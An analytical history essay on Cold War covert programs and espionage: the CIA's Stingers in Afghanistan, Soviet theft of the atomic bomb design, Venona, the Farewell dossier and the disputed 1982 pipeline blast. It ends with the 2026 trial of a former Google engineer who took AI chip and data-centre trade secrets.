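These numbers are probably much too high. Official Russian figures put Soviet losses for the whole war, from all causes, at 333 helicopters and 113 planes. If Stingers downed 269 Soviet aircraft, they would have caused 60 percent of those losses, although the rebels had them for less than two and a half of the nine years. The Army study may also have counted Afghan government aircraft, which would explain part of the discrepancy.

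ISI reported that the rebels had fired 187 missiles by August 1987 and that three quarters of them hit. But a hit did not always bring down an aircraft. A Soviet general described a troop helicopter that landed safely with more than 50 holes in it. ISI also had a motive to praise the weapon, since it was keeping some for itself, as many as 200 according to Kunkle. Kunkle estimates that each missile had about a 20 percent chance of downing its target.

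The Stinger changed how the Soviets flew. Jets stayed so high that their bombing became less accurate, and soldiers on the ground mocked the pilots as cosmonauts. Helicopter crews flew very low and took fewer risks. According to a press report from early 1987 in the CIA Reading Room, the missiles were effective around Kabul and Jalalabad, though Soviet aircraft still controlled the air. Within about a year, better flares and devices that dispersed exhaust heat had removed much of the danger. In 1988 the Soviets lost fewer than 50 aircraft.

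The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 1999 that Moscow had decided to leave before the Stinger missile could have influenced the decision. Soviet records support that timing. According to the National Security Archive, the decision came as early as October 1985. On November 13, 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev set a two-year deadline for withdrawal at a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. "I am afraid we are losing time!" he said, according to the notes of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, *Politburo on Afghanistan* (1986). Kuperman found no mention of the Stinger in the record of that meeting.

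The Politburo's silence about the Stinger on November 13, 1986 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meeting took place only seven weeks after the missile's first attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghans Have U.S. Stinger Missiles, Soviet Confirms* reported that Lieutenant General Mikhail Sotskov told reporters in December that Soviet forces had first registered the missile's use at the end of November. If that was true, the Politburo could not have discussed it on November 13. The dates show that the Stinger did not cause the decision to leave, but they do not rule out that it kept Soviet leaders from changing their minds over the next 15 months, before Gorbachev announced a timetable in February 1988.

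The American program as a whole probably mattered more than any single type of missile, because it helped sustain a stalemate that Gorbachev saw no way to break. It may also have prolonged the war. According to *Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War*, Soviet officials were exploring a way out as early as 1983, but American leaders turned them down because they wanted to exploit Soviet difficulties.

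### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The CIA worked hard to hide a program that Moscow knew about. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson offers an explanation for such behavior. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes it as a theory about escalation. In this theory, a government that intervenes in secret avoids rousing people at home who would demand a bigger war. The secrecy also signals to the rival that the intervention will stay limited. A rival that finds out has its own reasons to keep quiet, because exposure could force it to retaliate. Carson calls this "collusion", but a review in Lawfare explains that the word mostly refers to tacit cooperation.

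The Korean War is the best illustration. From late 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. Their planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and they had orders to stay away from the front to avoid capture. According to Arbitter (2020) in *Book Review*, they fought for two years. US officials knew about them and helped keep the secret. Confirmation came only in the early 1990s, from former pilots and Soviet archives. If the US government had announced during the war that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, it would have faced strong pressure to strike back at the Soviet Union.

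The sponsors behaved much as Carson would predict. They bought untraceable weapons and kept Americans out of the supply line, and both Zia and the CIA cited fear of Soviet retaliation as a reason for caution. Preble's *Covert Wars, To What End?* (2019) treats the program as an example of Carson's argument that secrecy shields leaders from hawks. But members of Congress such as Wilson knew about the program and successfully pressed for more weapons.

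The Soviet Union did not keep American aid secret either. It complained publicly that outside interference was prolonging the war, and Sotskov spoke publicly about the Stinger within three months of its first use. MERIP reported that the Reagan administration sometimes revealed the size of its aid when UN peace talks seemed to be going well, to signal that it had little interest in a settlement.

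The most likely reason for the difference is that exposure would have put more pressure on the United States to retaliate over Korea than on the Soviet Union to retaliate over Afghanistan. Soviet pilots killed Americans directly in Korea, while the United States only supplied Afghans who killed Soviet soldiers. Moscow could denounce those supplies without having to attack anyone, and blaming foreigners helped it explain why the Afghan government was so unpopular.

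The limits on each side's actions held up better than the secrecy. The United States sent no troops, and the Soviet Union never invaded Pakistan. When ISI sent rebel teams to attack targets on Soviet soil, Moscow threatened Pakistan, and in 1987 ISI stopped the raids.

### ISI's favorites and the civil war

ISI recognized seven rebel parties in Pakistan and favored the most radical Islamists among them. Several of the others, which were tribal and relatively secular, got much less, according to Informed Comment (2022), historian Juan Cole's blog. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, ISI's main favorite, was notorious for attacking other rebels. Pakistan wanted a government in Kabul that would depend on it and drop Afghan claims to Pakistani territory. Saudi Arabia also supported the most radical Sunnis, but Bronson describes its motive as containing Iran, which was helping Afghan Shiites.

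The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. The CIA director and his Afghanistan team toasted the agency's largest operation at headquarters, according to the National Security Archive. A State Department envoy had already warned of "a growing frustration, bordering on hostility" among Afghans because of the extremists whom Pakistan and the United States were backing. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Soviet Union (target: Afghanistan) 1979-91* recounts that Congress began to cut the budget and demanded that the aid go to other groups.

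The communist government survived for three more years on Soviet money and weapons. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop arming their clients, and in April 1992 Kabul fell. The victorious militias then used their foreign weapons on each other. Hekmatyar, who wanted to rule alone, shelled Kabul and killed thousands of its people.

Informed Comment concludes that American aid prepared the way for the Taliban, who took Kabul in 1996. The connection is indirect, since the Taliban became a major force only after the CIA had stopped its aid, and Hekmatyar was one of the rivals they defeated. The Taliban won support largely because they promised to end the disorder the armed parties had created.

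### The missing missiles

The Stingers had begun to disappear during the war. "We were handing them out like lollipops," an American intelligence official later said. Rebel commanders hoarded them for the fighting they expected after the Soviet withdrawal. In 1987 Iran seized 16 from a party that had crossed its border, although the commanders may have sold them to Iran instead. Pakistan sold one to China, which copied it, according to Slate.

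The CIA set aside $65 million to buy the Stinger missiles back, about twice what the original thousand had cost. It offered at least $100,000 apiece, which drove up the black-market price. Kuperman pointed out that a seller could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons. Kunkle estimates that 300 to 600 Stingers were still in the region by the late 1990s. U.S. intelligence agencies believed the Taliban had about 100 when the United States prepared to attack them in 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*.

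### American aid and al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden came to the war as one of several thousand Arab volunteers and founded al-Qaeda in Pakistan in 1988. No public record shows that the CIA paid or trained him, though critics often claim that it created him. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that he and his associates had their own sources of money and received little or no American help. The National Security Archive notes that CIA aid went through Pakistani intelligence to Afghan groups. Arab volunteers could rely on private donors, many of them in Saudi Arabia.

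The evidence of indirect help is stronger. The money sustained the war that brought the volunteers together, and some of the Afghan commanders who received American-supplied weapons also worked with the volunteers. One of these commanders, Jalaluddin Haqqani, let Arab volunteers build camps in the territory he controlled. Because ISI and the commanders handed out the weapons, American officials could not know how many the Arabs ended up with.

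At the 2001 trial of men accused of bombing two American embassies, a witness testified that in the mid-1990s he had bought a plane for bin Laden, who wanted to ship Stingers from Afghanistan to Sudan. At that time, anyone with enough money could look for Stingers on the black market, so the testimony is not evidence that the CIA armed bin Laden in the 1980s.

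## Soviet theft of the atomic bomb and of Western electronics

The Soviet Union had the Stinger missile's design before the first Stinger reached Afghanistan, and by then its spies had been collecting Western technology for decades. Two of their largest thefts show how far espionage can reduce a technological lead. In the 1940s Soviet agents stole the design of the American atomic bomb, which probably brought the first Soviet test forward by one or two years. From 1970 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, stole Western electronics on a far larger scale, but Soviet computers remained more than a decade behind Western ones.

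### Three spies at Los Alamos

The United States built its first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a wartime program with its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass worked there in 1944 and 1945 and spied for Moscow. None of them knew about the other two, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. They were communists and acted mainly out of conviction.

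The most valuable secret the spies gave away was implosion. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another to start a chain reaction. This design fails with plutonium because some plutonium atoms split on their own, and the stray neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had come together. Los Alamos solved the problem by surrounding a plutonium core with shaped explosive charges, called lenses, that squeeze it from all sides at once. Plutonium was much easier to manufacture than enriched uranium, so a country that understood implosion could have a bomb sooner.

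Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He came to Los Alamos with a British team and worked on implosion. He told Moscow how often plutonium atoms split on their own, which Soviet physicists didn't know because they had no plutonium to test, as the historian David Holloway explained in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In June 1945 Fuchs described in detail the plutonium bomb, the type that destroyed much of Nagasaki two months later. He also gave sketches of it to his courier, Harry Gold, according to *Spies*, a web page by the Los Alamos laboratory.

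Hall was 19, the youngest scientist on the project. In October 1944 he went to the Communist Party's office in New York and was soon talking to Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote for a Soviet newspaper. Hall gave him a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that Hall's information reached Moscow before Fuchs's. It was less detailed but let Soviet scientists check one spy's account against another's.

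Greenglass, an Army machinist, helped make parts for the implosion experiments and drew rough sketches of the molds for the explosive lenses. His wife carried his information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a ring of industrial spies. Soviet intelligence offered to pay for Greenglass to earn a degree at the University of Chicago after the war so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him.

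Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo also passed on information from the Canadian branch of the project. Historians identified another spy, surnamed Seborer, only in 2019. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), an informant's source had claimed that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but the records that might show what he actually gave were still secret.

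### From stolen design to working bomb

The Soviet Union was slow to use its intelligence on the atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1941, a Soviet agent in London delivered the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The German army was then approaching Moscow, and nobody acted on the report. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the West was trying to trick the Soviet Union into wasting its resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent.

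In September 1942 Stalin approved a research project, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Holloway estimates that it still employed no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin made it the state's highest priority only on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. For almost four years he had had good evidence that a bomb was feasible, but he would not spend heavily on building one until the Americans had used theirs.

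Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly, as Khariton later told Holloway. The device they tested on August 29, 1949, was "virtually identical in design" to the first American one, according to OSTI. Its yield was about 20 kilotons, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb.

Even with the design in hand, Soviet scientists had to repeat much of the work. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had first brought Fuchs into the British bomb project, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Khariton's group checked everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable. Secrecy added to the work, since Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet laboratory was working on the same problems,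 and Kurchatov became famous for scientific intuition because his source was hidden.

The bigger difficulty was getting uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. American forces had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets, and American bombers had destroyed a uranium plant north of Berlin. That December, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But Groves had underestimated how much uranium others would find once they looked. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the mountains of their zone of Germany, and prospectors later found more in Central Asia.

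In 1945 Khariton and a colleague tracked down a hundred tons of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov thought that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If he was right, the find saved about as much time as some historians credit to all the atomic spies, although a year saved on one reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb a year closer.

According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic program by 1951. About half mined or prospected for uranium, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. Prisoners dug ore and put up the building for the first plutonium-producing reactor. The reactor started in June 1948, but technical faults later shut it down for months.

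Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The test came two years late, but still early enough to alarm Washington. The choice of design also depended on the available material, because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had produced it earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have used the simpler gun design, and the secret of implosion would have mattered less.

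### How much time the theft saved

In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov told a senior official that the intelligence made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But the Soviet participants later disagreed about how much credit the spies deserved. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, former intelligence officers said in the 1990s that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists were furious and published secret records to show what they had worked out themselves. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an earlier conversation with Georgii Flerov, one of the bomb's physicists, who said that spying saved a little time, but that his country still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium.

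Most Western estimates are close to Flerov's. The highest comes from Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona* (1999), a history of Soviet espionage in America.

| Source | Time saved | Whose spying |
|---|---|---|
| Flerov, in Salon | One or two years at most | Fuchs and others |
| Holloway, in Carnegie Corporation of New York | "Months or even years" | All the spies |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | All the spies |
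| Nuclear Museum | One to two years | Fuchs |
| History Today | Six months to two years | Fuchs |
| Haynes and Klehr | Several years, and at much lower cost | Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass |

No one can test these figures, since they compare what happened with what might have happened. The timetable for plutonium supports the lower ones. The Soviets could not use a finished design until the reactor had made enough plutonium for a core, and they tested the bomb only 14 months after the reactor started. If Soviet physicists had designed the bomb on their own while others built the reactor, much of that work would have caused no delay. But the spies also helped Kurchatov choose what to build, and a wrong choice could have delayed the bomb by years.

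The Soviet project also benefited from public information. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and the US government published a technical account of its project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. In 1946, before anyone in Washington knew about Fuchs, the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet bomb came in 1949, one to four years earlier than forecast. Spying doesn't account for all of that difference, because the forecasters were also guessing about Soviet industry.

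Haynes and Klehr argue that the time saved by spying mattered politically, because Stalin became bolder once he knew he would soon break the American monopoly. Holloway's evidence suggests he would have been tough anyway. Stalin thought the United States would use the bomb to intimidate him, and decided the best response was to show no fear. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before he had a bomb.

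### Venona

American security officers wrongly believed that they had stopped Soviet spies. According to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), the Manhattan Project's internal history stated in 1944 that prompt action had kept any substantial information from leaking. The evidence to the contrary was in Soviet telegrams that the US Army had been copying but could not yet read.

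The Army's codebreakers began work on the telegrams in February 1943, in a program later codenamed Venona. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and then added random digits from a sheet that they were supposed to use only once. If nobody reuses a sheet, the cipher is unbreakable. During the war, however, the Soviets printed some sheets twice. When two messages use the same random digits, a codebreaker can subtract one message from the other to cancel the digits out. What remains depends only on the two coded texts, so the codebreaker can gradually work out the codebook.

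Readable passages began to appear in 1946, and by 1948 the team was recovering numerous messages, according to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*. The FBI then had to work out who the codenames stood for. Some people were easy to identify. One telegram gave the real first name of Julius Rosenberg's wife, Ethel. Hall's codename was "MLAD", Russian for "youngster". A few agents appeared so rarely that nobody has identified them.

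The telegrams pointed to Fuchs in 1949. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he denied spying when a British interrogator confronted him that December, confessed a month later, and received the maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. His confession led the FBI to Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Julius Rosenberg. The United States executed Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in June 1953. Hall admitted nothing under questioning. The only good evidence against him was Venona, which the government would not reveal in court, so he never faced charges.

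The codebreakers caught the spies too late to protect the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its copy five months before Fuchs confessed. Moscow learned about Venona in 1949 from Kim Philby, its agent in British intelligence, but could not stop it because the Americans already had copies of the old telegrams. The United States kept Venona secret until 1995. Soviet officials dismissed reports about Fuchs as imperialist propaganda, and many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb learned only around 1990 how much of their work had come from abroad.

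### Line X and the Farewell documents

Two engineers from Rosenberg's network, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, escaped to the Soviet bloc and helped set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. The American economist Gus Weiss mentions this in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence about a later and much larger theft. Weiss served on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, and helped plan the American response to that theft.

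By the 1970s the Soviet Union trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics. In 1970 it created a KGB department, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. The department's officers abroad, known as Line X, worked from lists of what Soviet industry and the armed forces needed.

While the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to improve relations, Soviet delegations toured American companies. In one agricultural delegation of about 100 people, roughly a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm as well, which left the Pentagon no time to object.

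A government study led by Weiss recommended against selling the Soviets powerful computers, and President Richard Nixon banned such sales in 1974. Soviet engineers then had to design the machines themselves or rely on Line X to steal them. Weiss suspected an organized campaign of theft, but American intelligence officials told him there was no evidence.

The evidence came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T brought in for the KGB. Vetrov knew a Frenchman named Prévost from an earlier posting in Paris. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), Prévost had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials and had ties to the DST, France's counterintelligence service. In 1981 Vetrov began photographing KGB documents for the DST, which codenamed him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents. President François Mitterrand told Ronald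 Reagan about the source in July, and the French passed the material to the CIA.

The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave over 100 leads to the officers' recruits. They showed that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection goals, with the heaviest losses to the West in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. Weiss concluded that the Soviet Union was basing much of its military and civilian research on research from the West, especially the United States.

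### Why stolen electronics did not close the gap

Line X met most of its goals over a decade of spying, but the Soviet Union did not catch up. Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The country never built a supercomputer of its own, and Line X never obtained the design for one. Weiss's "more than a decade" and Sagdeev's 15 years are loose estimates by different people, so comparing them doesn't show that the gap grew. The lag might have been longer without the theft.

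The atomic bomb was easier to copy than Western electronics. A bomb that worked in 1945 still worked in 1949, so the Soviets had time to build the industry it needed. By the time a Soviet factory had learned to make a stolen chip, Western companies would have moved on to better ones. A country also needs only a few bombs to have a deterrent, and can make them at almost any cost. Chips are useful in large numbers, which a factory can produce only if it keeps defects rare. Weiss found that Soviet plants had poor quality control and that their managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products.

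The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists before it stole from Los Alamos. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure in the MAUD report. When Kurchatov first saw that report, in late 1942, he could tell that very good physicists had written it. He knew which parts of the stolen material to trust and how to use them. Holloway believes Kurchatov's team would have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

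The Soviet hydrogen bomb is good evidence that copying had not made Soviet physicists dependent on espionage. Fuchs had passed on some American ideas for such a bomb, but they were misleading, and Holloway found no sign of later leaks. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet physicists worked out their own design, which they tested in August 1953 with a yield of 400 kilotons. A more advanced version reached 1.6 megatons in 1955. Soviet scientists had learned the subject while checking each of Fuchs's figures.

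Copying had a worse effect on Soviet computing. In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, released in 1964, and cut back work on several Soviet designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The decision gave Soviet users a common standard and access to a large stock of Western software. But engineers who spend their time reproducing a foreign machine start a generation behind and get less practice at designing the next one. Historians still debate whether the Soviet designs would have done better.

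Stolen knowledge therefore helps most when the thief already has the people and factories to use it, or can build them before the knowledge goes out of date. The same applies to stolen model weights, which are useless without the chips to run them.

### The CIA's altered goods

Vetrov's documents included a list of the technology that Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States should supply some of it, in versions that would look genuine and fail later. Weiss thought that the plan could hardly lose. If the KGB discovered it, Soviet engineers would begin to distrust everything that Line X had stolen, including the goods that worked. (AI companies can try something similar by altering a model's outputs to spoil copies of it.)

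Casey and Reagan both liked the idea. The CIA ran the operation abroad and the FBI ran it in the United States, while American companies helped prepare the goods. By Weiss's account, the Soviets put altered chips in military equipment, installed faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and used defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added false information about stealth aircraft and space defense.

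Weiss is a well-placed witness, but he was describing the success of his own idea. He cites a report in the magazine Aviation Week for the program itself, and he cites no Soviet records of the damage. He also writes, based on a conversation with the head of NASA, that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, but the Soviet shuttle looked very much like the one NASA flew. Weiss states that the KGB never detected the operation. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, later said that the Soviets checked their secret purchases thoroughly, which would have made the plan harder, though he too had a reputation to protect.

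Warning allies about Line X was a simpler use of the documents and probably did more harm to the KGB. Casey sent his deputy to warn the NATO governments, and they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Vetrov was in prison by then. He had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigators discovered his spying. According to Weiss, the Soviet Union executed him in 1983.

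### The pipeline explosion of 1982

The best-known story about the operation is that the CIA used altered software to blow up a Soviet gas pipeline. Its main source is *At the Abyss*, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who worked for the NSC in 1982. The columnist William Safire had already spread the story in a February column carried by the Taipei Times (2004), crediting Weiss with the explosion and calling it a triumph that helped win the Cold War.

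By Reed's account, the Soviets needed software to control the pumps and valves of a new pipeline from Siberia. The United States refused to sell it, so the KGB sent an agent to steal it from a Canadian company. American intelligence learned of this through Vetrov's documents and altered the software with the company's help. The program worked normally for a while, then reset pump speeds and valves until the pressure was far more than the pipe's joints and welds could bear. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" and wrote that American infrared satellites had detected it. Safire put its force at three kilotons.

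Vasily Pchelintsev called this "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He had run the KGB's office in Tyumen, the Siberian region where the explosion would most likely have happened. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April, about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk. A government commission had blamed the builders, who had not weighted the pipe down in the marsh or included a bend to let it expand. The pipe rose out of the ground and stretched on a warm day, then shrank in the cold at night and snapped. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 meters away. Nobody was hurt, and workers repaired the damage in a day. The pipelines supplied the Soviet city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe.

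Pchelintsev had an obvious motive to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB, and the commission's report is not public. He confirmed that the Soviet Union had kept a huge fire secret for 22 years, so the lack of Soviet reports at the time does not disprove Reed's story. But his explanation is detailed and plausible, and Reed's account has other weaknesses.

The timing is one reason to doubt Reed's account. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. If Reed meant Pchelintsev's April fire, then within three months the CIA had to alter the software and let the KGB steal it, and the Soviets had to install it and run it for a while before it failed. Reed dated the explosion to the summer, but even that would have been very fast. The export pipeline that the United States most wanted to stop did not deliver gas to Western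 Europe until 1984.

The story also lacks documentary support. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retold it and dated the explosion to around Halloween, but the Archive's researchers had found no government records of the explosion and relied largely on Reed. Reed wrote that nobody kept written minutes when officials decided how to use Vetrov's material. Weiss's article mentions the faulty turbines but not altered pipeline software or an explosion. He may have left them out because they were still secret in 1996, but he died in November 2003, before Safire's column gave him the credit.

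The program of altered goods probably existed in roughly the form Weiss describes. The evidence for the explosion is much weaker. Reed may have heard about a real fire and a real plan to sabotage pipeline equipment, and combined them into one story.

If Reed was right, the operation was also far more dangerous than he and Safire admitted. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, argued in a column for the paper, *Farewell Dossier*, that secretly causing such an explosion on Soviet territory would fit the definition of an act of war. Safire assumed the KGB was too embarrassed to complain because it had stolen the software, but Bivens thought Moscow could have gone to the United Nations or retaliated by blowing up something in Oklahoma or Louisiana. By Safire's own account, the blast alarmed American officials worried about a nuclear exchange, and Soviet officers could also have mistaken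 it for a nuclear attack.

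## Stealing a model: the Google insider case and the protection of weights

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied the company's AI secrets, seems to have worked mainly for himself, unlike the KGB's Line X, which stole what Soviet industry and the armed forces had requested. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of doing so to benefit China. In August the judge threw out the second part of the verdict because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Ding took designs for chips and for the software that runs them, but he did not take any model's weights, which are harder to smuggle out and easier to use.

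### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. Google monitored data leaving its network, so he copied the contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

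About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu e-mailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

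Google noticed Ding only when he uploaded more files from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. In late December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which were 19 months old. Security video also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China. FBI agents searched his home the day before his flight and arrested him in March.

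The government's count of the files grew from more than 500 in March 2024 (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*) to 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages by June 2026 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions only "more than two thousand pages", probably because it counts just the documents that contained trade secrets.

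### What was in them

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs, and the machines and software built around it. Two concerned Google's systems for graphics processors, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Google developed its own chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

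A company that wanted to copy the TPU from these documents would still need a factory able to make it. The software designs were probably more useful to a Chinese start-up, because they explained how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Ding's company, Zhisuan, apparently gained nothing from the documents. His lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never used them to build a product and seemed unable to get the company going (MLex, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. His lawyers maintained that the files were personal notes.

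### Why the espionage verdict fell

American law treats economic espionage as a more serious crime than theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors charged Ding with both crimes for each of the seven categories.

| Counts | Charge | Maximum per count | Jury, January 2026 | Judge |
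|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | Guilty | Upheld in June |
| 8–14 | Economic espionage | 15 years | Guilty | Acquitted in August |

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to prove a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Timing was still a difficulty, because the thefts that prosecutors presented to the jury ended in April 2023, and nearly all the evidence about the Chinese state came from the last months of that year. Ding cited national AI policy in a presentation for investors and applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from December listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

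At the June hearing, Judge Chhabria said he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what Ding did in September or October. A prosecutor replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022. Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers, but Chhabria did not think the government had presented that download to the jury as a theft.

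Judge Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to his August order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

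On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

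The US government continued to pursue the Chinese side of the case. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A MiraclePlus affiliate had invested in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake. The sanctions law covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department did not need to show what the court had found missing.

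On this evidence, Ding was not a proxy. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors usually prove a link to a state through messages, payments or a documented relationship. China's talent programs can encourage theft without any of these. A government that announces which technologies it wants and pays people who bring them home may benefit from thefts it never ordered. It has less to deny than a government that sponsors a spy, but it doesn't control who steals or what they take.

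### Insiders in the chip industry

Chip companies also face insider theft, and the recipient is not always Chinese. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three people for taking secrets about the most advanced manufacturing process at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, and got the information from former colleagues. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer win orders from TSMC.

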